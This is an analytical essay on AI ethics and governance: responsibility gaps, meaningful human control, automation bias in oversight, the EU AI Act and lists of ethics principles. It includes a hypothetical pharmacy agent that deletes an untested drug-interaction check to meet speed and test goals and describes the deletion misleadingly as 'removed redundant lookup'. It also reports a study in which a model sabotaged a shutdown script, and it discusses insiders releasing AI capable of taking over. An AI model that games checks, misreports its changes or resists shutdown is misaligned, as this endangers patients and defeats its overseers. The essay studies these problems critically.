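Bostrom and colleagues aim to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral and political views. Their principle of conditional stabilization is the hardest test of that aim. Under this principle, somebody should take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. For example, superintelligence might help someone invent a cheap doomsday device that almost anyone could build. Preventing a catastrophe might then require intensive global surveillance, the suppression of scientific knowledge, or a "singleton", meaning a single authority at the top of the world order that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, but it could also take other forms.

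In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that if a country insisted on developing a technology that could destroy the biosphere, and persuasion failed, other states should use force to stop it, even before it had attacked anyone.

The claim of neutrality rests mainly on the word "conditional". A liberal who detests surveillance might still prefer it to extinction, so both liberals and authoritarians could accept it if there were no other way to survive. But a global surveillance system would have to be built before it was needed, and its owners could misuse it even if the emergency never came. Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met, and an official who wanted the power would have a motive to say it had.

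An example with invented numbers shows why the arrows may not point the same way. Suppose that a world authority would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% but create an 8% risk of permanent dictatorship. People who consider such a dictatorship half as bad as extinction would count the 8% risk of dictatorship as equivalent to a 4% risk of extinction, and accept the authority. People who consider the two equally bad would count it as equivalent to 8%, and refuse. The first group should therefore give more weight to central control and the second group less, even though the facts are the same for both.

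Some of the circumstances Bostrom and colleagues describe strengthen the case for refusing. For example, their warning about automated security forces is a reason to avoid concentrations of power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that Bostrom's reasoning makes political liberty look dangerous, because free societies are good at producing new technology. Buterin's preference for defences that need no central authority is a direct alternative, but it would fail against a weapon that nothing can defend against.

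The claim to neutrality is much more plausible for other desiderata. Almost every moral view supports technical safety research that costs little, and many support giving something to people who bear a risk. For conditional stabilization, the method usefully identifies what people would disagree about, but it cannot identify a direction they would all support.

### Hendrycks and the charge against utilitarianism

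A different challenge concerns the people who apply such principles. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, September 2026) argues that utilitarianism has too much influence inside AI companies and could lead to human extinction. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, so he shares the fear of extinction that motivates many of the people he criticises.

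His argument begins with an estimate by Bostrom and colleagues that the resources humanity could reach in space might support about 10<sup>35</sup> biological human lives or at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital minds. If each digital mind counts as much as a person, even a 1 in 10<sup>48</sup> chance of securing that future would outweigh the lives of everyone now on Earth. A strict utilitarian might therefore accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of happy AIs.

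Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Employees of AI companies who believe AIs would make better decisions might then release systems capable of taking over. He calls this an insider threat and suggests that the US government should block utilitarians' influence within the companies once AI can do most AI research. He considers utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists who welcome replacement by fitter machines, because compassion makes the utilitarian view more persuasive.

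Hendrycks gives stronger evidence that such people exist than that they would act this way. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, not a survey result. Hendrycks also lists personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, but he allows that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Of the two writers he quotes on handing control to AI, one has worked at a think tank called Forethought and the other still does, so neither example shows what employees of an AI company would do.

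People disagreed about the article in an Effective Altruism Forum thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The person who started the thread rejected the article's conclusions but called it well informed and urged effective altruists to prepare an answer. One commenter replied that the movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively". A utilitarian can also want humans to remain in control, because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another commenter pointed out that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs must first learn to control what AI pursues, since an AI with arbitrary goals would not aim at anyone's happiness.

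These replies show that utilitarianism does not automatically recommend replacing people, but the worry remains because the utilitarian case for human survival would weaken if researchers became confident that AIs could be happy. Jonas's imperative does not depend on whether AIs can be happy. Williams (November 2026) similarly complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement had become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and called on humanists to take the lead instead.

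Hendrycks proposes a theory called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. It explains why parents may put their own children first, and he expects it to protect humanity from replacement. Commenters in the forum thread objected that it could also excuse racism and nationalism, since people often feel more connected to those who resemble them. One added that Hendrycks had rejected impartiality mainly because he disliked its conclusion, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason.

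Eigenism would also weaken the girl's claim to a share of the benefits. She has almost no connection with an AI developer in California, so an Eigenist developer could give her wellbeing very little weight while exposing her to the same risk as his own family. The Risk Compensation Principle requires only the ordinary belief that people who endanger strangers for their own project owe them something in return, so it does not depend on Eigenism or on the utilitarian aim of maximising wellbeing.

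## Human control and answerability, from 2004

A developer could pay everyone it puts at risk without anyone deciding who is at fault when something goes wrong. Fault requires a particular person who deserves the blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would increasingly do harm for which no one deserves the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias began with ordinary products. A maker describes how a product behaves in normal use, and anyone who uses it that way accepts responsibility for what follows. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias based both judgments on a principle from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do.

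Some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. He then supposed that the vehicle could learn. It films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was and uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the fall, and the programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars.

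The general argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control and foresee it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can control or foresee everything it does.
3. Therefore learning machines will do some harm for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

Matthias did not expect society to avoid this gap by giving up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. In a conventional program, someone can find the faulty line and the person who wrote it. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer this from tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, makes some mistakes unavoidable. Matthias gives the example of lifts in a 90-floor tower that learn to wait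 at floor 34 during a week-long conference and must later unlearn this. If they strand an executive for half an hour and the executive misses a meeting, the maker may be able to prove that average waiting times are falling, but Matthias denied that this settles who is responsible.

Unlike these lifts, most AI agents in 2026 keep the same weights while they work. But their weights are just as unreadable, and the agents meet situations their makers never tested.

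The second premise is the weakest, because people can often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how it will come about. Matthias described a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and then injures a small child. Its maker might not have foreseen the galloping, but anyone could foresee that a moving toy might run into a child, and the maker could have limited its speed. If responsibility requires only some foresight, as Berdinesen holds, many apparent gaps disappear.

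### Assigning responsibility in advance

Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, replied that a gap is not inevitable, because people choose how to allocate responsibility for a technology while they are developing it. A law or contract can give someone a duty to test a system, watch it in use or pay for any harm. After an accident, people can then judge whether that person did their duty, even if the accident was unpredictable. Matthias himself accepted that the maker of the lifts might be at fault for selling them without a proper warning.

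The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. The injured child could receive compensation if the robot was defective. The executive could not, because the directive covers injury and property damage but not a lost business deal.

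Besides money, a victim may want an explanation, an official who has to defend the decision in public, someone who must prevent a repetition, and someone to blame. Liability without fault is designed to work without blaming anyone, so it makes the responsibility gap less harmful but doesn't close it.

Assigning duties in advance can also put blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system over which they had little control and so protect the companies behind it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety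 driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation produces. It is hard to judge whether the driver took too much of the blame, because she neglected a clear duty but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

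### Is the gap any larger than usual?

Responsibility was difficult to assign long before machines could learn. Hundreds of people may contribute to an airliner, and *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to tell who was responsible for a failure. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that societies already have a way of dealing with this. Regulators decide how often a type of product may fail. If a bridge or a drug fails more often than that, its makers or regulators are at fault. If it meets the standard and someone still dies, there may be nobody to blame, but using the product was not necessarily wrong.

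This reply relies on the kind of statistic that Matthias dismissed. A low failure rate can justify putting lifts into service, but the executive still has nobody to blame for that afternoon. Simpson and Müller would accept this, since they think people can tolerate some blameless harm. Their reply is strongest for a machine with one job, because engineers can measure how often it fails. It is weaker for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can state a failure rate for tasks its users have not yet thought of.

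### How "meaningful human control" began

The problem seemed most urgent in war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmer might not have been able to predict the act, the commander could not control it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

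Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase soon spread through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. Almost everyone rejects a weapon that applies force with no human control. But a soldier who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise meaningful control either. According to van de Poel, the person needs adequate information and enough time to reflect and decide. He adds that soldiers using ordinary weapons often lack both, so a fair test of a new weapon is whether it increases or reduces their control.

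Diplomats could agree on the phrase because it did not specify how much information and time were enough. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more precise.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) supplied a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Like Matthias, they started from Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road is in control of the car even when the road is empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions:

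- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone's arm responds to a reason people care about, even though nobody is watching it. Having a human operator also does not guarantee that a system meets either condition. Van de Poel extends the idea from what a system does to how it changes over time.

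### An engineer who approves everything

Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI agent to improve its ordering software. The company tells the agent to make the site faster and keep every automated test passing. The agent makes 240 changes a day, and an engineer approves them in six batches of 40, using summaries that the agent writes. Each batch takes 20 minutes, or 30 seconds a change.

One slow step in the software compares each new order with the customer's other medicines. No test covers this step, so the agent removes it and describes the change as "removed redundant lookup". The engineer approves the batch. A week later, a customer receives two drugs that are dangerous together.

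The system fails the tracking condition. The pharmacy had an overwhelming reason to keep the check, but the agent responded only to speed and test results. It would have removed the check no matter how many customers depended on it.

It also fails the tracing condition. The engineer knew that approving changes was part of the job but could not understand 40 of them in 20 minutes. The manager who set this pace knew how many changes went through each day but little about how the agent behaved. The agent's developer understood the model better than anyone at the pharmacy but had never heard of the step that checked for dangerous combinations. In a legal sense, the company's records will trace the change to the person who approved it, but not to anyone who both understood what the agent might do and was in a position to take responsibility for it.

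The failures can occur separately. If the company had written a test for dangerous combinations, the agent would have responded to the right reason, even with the same hurried engineer. If the engineer had read every change thoroughly and still missed this one, someone could have answered for the approval, but the agent would still not have responded to customers' safety.

Reviewing each change for ten minutes would take 40 hours a day, the full working time of five engineers. Matthias anticipated this difficulty when he wrote that if every machine could have a human expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Reviewing changes according to their risk would take less time. If only 12 of the 240 changes affect the handling of medicines, an engineer could spend ten minutes on each of those in the same two hours a day. But someone has to identify those 12 correctly, and it should not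 be the agent that called the safety check redundant.

### Do human overseers catch errors?

Even an attentive engineer might miss the change. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to problems, and they knew it was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time.

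Professionals do better, but experience doesn't fully protect them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
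|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Only five of the radiologists were very experienced. A real system that was wrong so often would soon lose its users' trust, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because people stop expecting them.

Overseers did better in a natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made a computer system show them some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had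 evidence independent of the score, whereas the pharmacy's engineer relied on the agent's own summary.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is discouraging for oversight of advanced AI, because the AI will more often be better than the people. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and an overseer who makes a system slightly worse on ordinary cases might still be worth having if they prevent one disaster.

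If 1% of the 240 changes the pharmacy's agent makes each day were harmful, and the engineer caught 59% of them, as the students did when their aid gave no warning, about one harmful change would get through each day. Engineers may be more careful than students, but when an agent works this fast, even a modest rate of missed errors can cause regular harm.

### Green's criticism of oversight laws

Many laws nevertheless treat a human overseer as the main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions based solely on an algorithm, while others tell officials to use their own discretion or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues from the evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe.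 A government can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when the algorithm is wrong.

Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before a public agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the proposal.

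The Allegheny case shows that Green's first criticism doesn't apply everywhere. His proposal allows for this, since an agency could use evidence of that kind. The proposal would be harder to apply to frontier AI, because developers change their models every few months. A study of how well engineers supervise one model may reveal little about the next, which makes different mistakes and explains them more persuasively.

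### Stopping a system and controlling it

The power to stop a system is much narrower than meaningful human control. It requires a working mechanism, someone with the authority to use it and a system that does not resist. It does not require the system to respond to anyone's moral reasons, or the person who can stop it to understand what it is doing. Inspectors can test the mechanism by using it, but assessing tracking and tracing takes judgement. This difference may be why official texts are clearest about the power to stop a system.

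Stopping a system only helps if someone notices the problem in time, and switching off the pharmacy's agent would not restore the check it had already removed. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it would be for a flight-control computer in mid-air.

Four recent texts and sets of statements ask for different combinations of these things.

| | Power to stop | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) | Yes | No, but people can override the system's output | In part: overseers must be able to understand the system |
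| Microsoft's draft code (September 2026) | Yes | In part: models must put the rules before the task | No |
| The UK's proposed Manchester Compact (November 2026) | Yes, as part of being able to "step in" | Yes, as an aim | In part: developers must disclose risks and accept outside checks |
| US and Chinese statements (November 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | No, only human involvement in military decisions |

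Article 14 has the most detailed requirements. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so it would probably not cover the pharmacy's agent. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

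That last requirement shows that legislators knew of the problem, but awareness may not solve it. In a second flight-simulator study, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues trained some participants to recognise automation bias. The training made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems that the aid didn't report. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match separately. This should work better than two people watching the same screen, provided that neither assumes the other will be careful. The article still doesn't meet the tracing condition, because someone can be able to understand a system without accepting responsibility for its effects.

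Microsoft AI's 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published for consultation, sets out how its models should behave. The company intends it to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. It must also count any violation of the code as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*) and may not hide its reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

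The rule on shutdown responds to behavior that researchers have observed. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Palisade Research, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The rule on violations goes further than the shutdown rule, because it would give a model reason to abandon a task it could finish only by breaking the code. That rule would help at the pharmacy only if the code, or the company's instructions, made clear that safety checks matter.

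Rules for models do not settle who is responsible for what the models do. Microsoft connected the two in an earlier policy paper, calling accountability the "bedrock" of its ethical principles and saying that the people who design and operate machines must remain accountable to everyone else. Its more recent *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control by whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company could meet that standard even if nobody there understood the model well enough to answer for it.

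The British proposal is broader. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. The first is that AI "does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Doing what people want is close to tracking, but the statement does not specify whose wishes count when a company, its customers and its government want different things from the same model.

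Burnham was most concerned about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. Tracing would be especially difficult here, because the people who started the process might not understand the resulting system. It is also unclear whether anyone could keep the promise of control. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

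The United States and China made much vaguer statements after Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should be "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

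In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower but more definite, because it named the decision and required control over it, which is a stronger standard than involvement. An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a target chosen by software is involved in the decision, but is in nearly the same position as the soldier with the "fire" button whom Roff and Moyes described.

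## Shared lists of AI ethics principles and their passage into law, from 2016

"Human control" is one of many phrases that governments and companies have endorsed without settling what they require. Most of the others come from lists of AI ethics principles, which companies, governments and professional bodies published in large numbers from 2016. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the era of "AI Principles" to about 2015 to 2020, and describes the policy debate since then as largely divorced from philosophy. Some of the principles nevertheless became law in the European Union.

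### Four principles from bioethics and a fifth

AI4People, a European project whose twelve experts worked under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, tried to merge the existing lists instead of adding another. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, took six documents, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI and a report by a House of Lords committee, and counted 47 principles in them. Most fitted the four principles of bioethics that van de Poel had used for experimental technology:

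- Beneficence: AI should promote wellbeing, which in some documents includes that of all sentient creatures or the planet.
- Non-maleficence: developers should protect privacy, prevent misuse and be cautious about what AI may become able to do.
- Autonomy: people should choose which decisions to hand over to machines and be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
- Justice: AI should bring benefits that people share, and should not create or preserve unfair discrimination.

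Floridi and colleagues added explicability to the principles of bioethics, combining intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). They reasoned that a small fraction of humanity designs AI systems that change everyone else's lives, and hardly anyone can see how those systems work, whereas in a hospital it is usually clear who is the doctor and who is the patient.

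They argue that people cannot apply the other four principles without the fifth. Someone who does not understand what a system does cannot tell whether it is doing good or harm, or decide sensibly what to delegate to it. If the system treats somebody unjustly, people need to know why before they can hold the right organisation to account.

Floridi and colleagues concluded that the five principles capture the meaning of all 47. This is less impressive than it sounds, because such broad headings can cover almost anything. A warning about AI that rapidly improves itself and a rule about keeping customers' addresses private both count as non-maleficence, although a company could fully follow one and ignore the other. All six documents also came from organisations based in Europe or North America.

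### What 84 documents agreed on

Within a year, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) published a much larger review. They found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released after 2016, and grouped the contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Examples of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
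| Transparency | 73 | Whether developers should disclose their source code, their use of data, the system's limits or only the fact that they use AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether it means avoiding bias, or also a right to appeal and a share of the benefits |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Whether harm means discrimination, loss of privacy, bodily injury or something wider |
| Responsibility | 60 | Whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry should answer for AI |
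| Privacy | 47 | Whether to protect it with technical measures, more research or new laws |

The other six were beneficence (41 documents), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Beneficence and autonomy, two of the four bioethical principles, were each missing from more than half of the documents, which suggests that the six lists AI4People chose were not typical.

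Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same word differed over what it meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to and how to put it into practice. These differences often followed the issuer's interests. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits for transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Some recommendations also conflicted. Collecting larger and more varied datasets can reduce bias, but it is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over data about themselves.

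The counts also depend on how the reviewers grouped words. They put "precaution" under non-maleficence and "reversibility" under justice, so readers cannot tell from the totals how many documents supported the precautionary principle or Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions.

### Why principles worked better in medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, accepted that AI ethics had converged on something like medical ethics but doubted that it would work as well. He contrasted the two fields in four respects:

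1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests. AI developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders, and the people a system judges may not even be its customers.
2. Medicine has had centuries to work out what makes a good doctor, and it revised its standards after abuses such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of good practice.
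3. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and precedents that turn principles into everyday rules. Similar methods exist for software, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities.
4. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. Most software engineers don't need a licence, so one whom a professional association expels can carry on working.

Mittelstadt also thought the agreement was partly an illusion. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which people with different political beliefs can reasonably interpret differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the required qualification. Software that picks exactly those 70 people treats equally qualified applicants alike, but it chooses 50% of the men and 20% of the women. If it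 instead picks 35 from each group, the shares are equal, but it must reject at least 15 qualified men and accept at least 15 unqualified women. Supporters of either rule could sign a pledge to use fair AI. Mittelstadt argues that every step from a principle to a requirement needs its own justification, so their agreement on the pledge would not justify either rule.

Defenders of principles reply that nobody should expect principles alone to decide a case. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made the four principles standard in medicine, meant them as starting points that people must specify and weigh against each other in each case. Mittelstadt himself notes that doctors rarely cite the principles when they treat patients, and instead follow hospital policies and precedents that already take the principles into account.

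*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) applies the same idea to programmers. It proposes that development teams deliberate about ethics as part of their ordinary work, because codes of conduct guide them poorly. For example, a team asked to keep birds off a property could compare methods before building anything. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) offers a different defence of principles, arguing that their main value is their influence on the culture of AI development.

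The reply is right about what principles are for, and AI4People added 20 recommendations to its five principles. One was an EU agency that would supervise AI much as the European Medicines Agency supervises drugs. But the reply doesn't address Mittelstadt's main point. A starting point helps only if somebody has the skill, time and authority to go further, and in 2019 AI development, unlike medicine, mostly lacked such people. He therefore wanted licences for developers of high-risk AI, independent audits, and more attention to the ethics of companies than to that of individual programmers.

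### An experiment on a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes what developers decide. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

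Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one, modelled on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, they could either copy data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 41 out of 49 (84%) chose to stay late, as did 47 out of 56 (84%) of those who had not. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

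The experiment was too small to show that codes are useless. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would probably have missed an effect that changed one answer in ten. The comparison group had also read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing. What people say they would do may also differ from what they do at work, where they have deadlines and managers.

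Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, but it has been quite influential. Thilo Hagendorff relied on it in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and concluded that guidelines have almost no effect on people who work in technology. The data do not support such a broad claim.

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars appear cleaner during emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written such software, but some of the others would have. From this side result, McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may guide developers better than codes do, although students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

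Research on other workplaces suggests that codes of ethics need enforcement to work. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, in which merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, likewise found that developers who used a step-by-step ethical method displayed more responsibility, even though they were required to use it. Few companies give anyone the authority to require such measures. In interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies said they had little freedom to make decisions. They could get products changed by appealing to legal compliance or product quality, but these appeals did not work for many other concerns.

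Developers now also write principles into the instructions they give to AI agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) analysed 40,079 instruction files for coding agents and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. In a closer reading of 702 samples, accountability mostly meant requiring the agent to stop for a person's approval, rather than requiring anyone to review its work. The hurried engineer at the online pharmacy would have met this standard by approving each batch. Fairness mainly meant making software accessible to disabled people and adapting it to other languages and regions, and no instruction in the sample concerned discrimination.

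### Whose principles?

Other critics object that the lists hide questions of power. Of the 84 documents, the United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, while African and South American countries took part only through international organisations. Private companies issued 19, more than any other type of organisation. Mittelstadt reports the charge that companies publish their lists to look virtuous and delay regulation, and finds it hard to dismiss because a company's public promise gives lawmakers a reason to wait. Floridi himself later criticised organisations that pick whichever principles justify what they already do, as Loriga recounts in *The ethics of regulation* (2026).

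The lists can also narrow the debate by presenting moral problems as design faults. When a police force wants to buy facial recognition software, a fairness principle may lead developers to make it equally accurate for all skin colours. The principle is less likely to lead anyone to ask whether the police should have the software, or who should decide. A programmer in a deliberating team is in a similar position, because managers have usually decided what to build before the team discusses how to build it.

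Explicability is open to the same objection. Floridi and colleagues began from the inequality between those who design AI and those who live with it, but an explanation gives the second group knowledge without power over the result. Someone refused a bank loan benefits from knowing why only if they can challenge the decision, which is why AI4People also recommended ways of obtaining redress.

The claim that lists delay regulation fits companies better than it fits the European Union. Large AI firms set up ethics or safety committees and then dismantled most of them in the 2020s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the European Commission proposed a binding law in 2021, only two years after its expert group published a list of principles.

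### The OECD and UNESCO texts

Many governments endorsed two lists, neither of which is legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, issued principles in 2019 that 42 countries adopted immediately. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a longer text backed by its 193 members.

The OECD text has five principles and gives economic growth a prominent place. It covers explicability fairly well, because it calls for people harmed by an AI system to be able to challenge its output. UNESCO's text has ten principles, gives more weight to the environment, and is more definite about what it rules out. It rejects using AI for social scoring (rating people's general conduct) or mass surveillance, and holds that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

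The OECD's shorter text had a clearer effect on European law than UNESCO's, since legislators based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. The Act also bans social scoring, which UNESCO's text rejects, but the European Commission had proposed a ban several months before UNESCO adopted that text.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the opacity of AI as a reason for the law. People often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether it treated, say, a job applicant unfairly. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring borrowers, are legal, but providers must manage the risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. For limited risks, such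 as those from chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no rules for most other uses. Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce the risks to society.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

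| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
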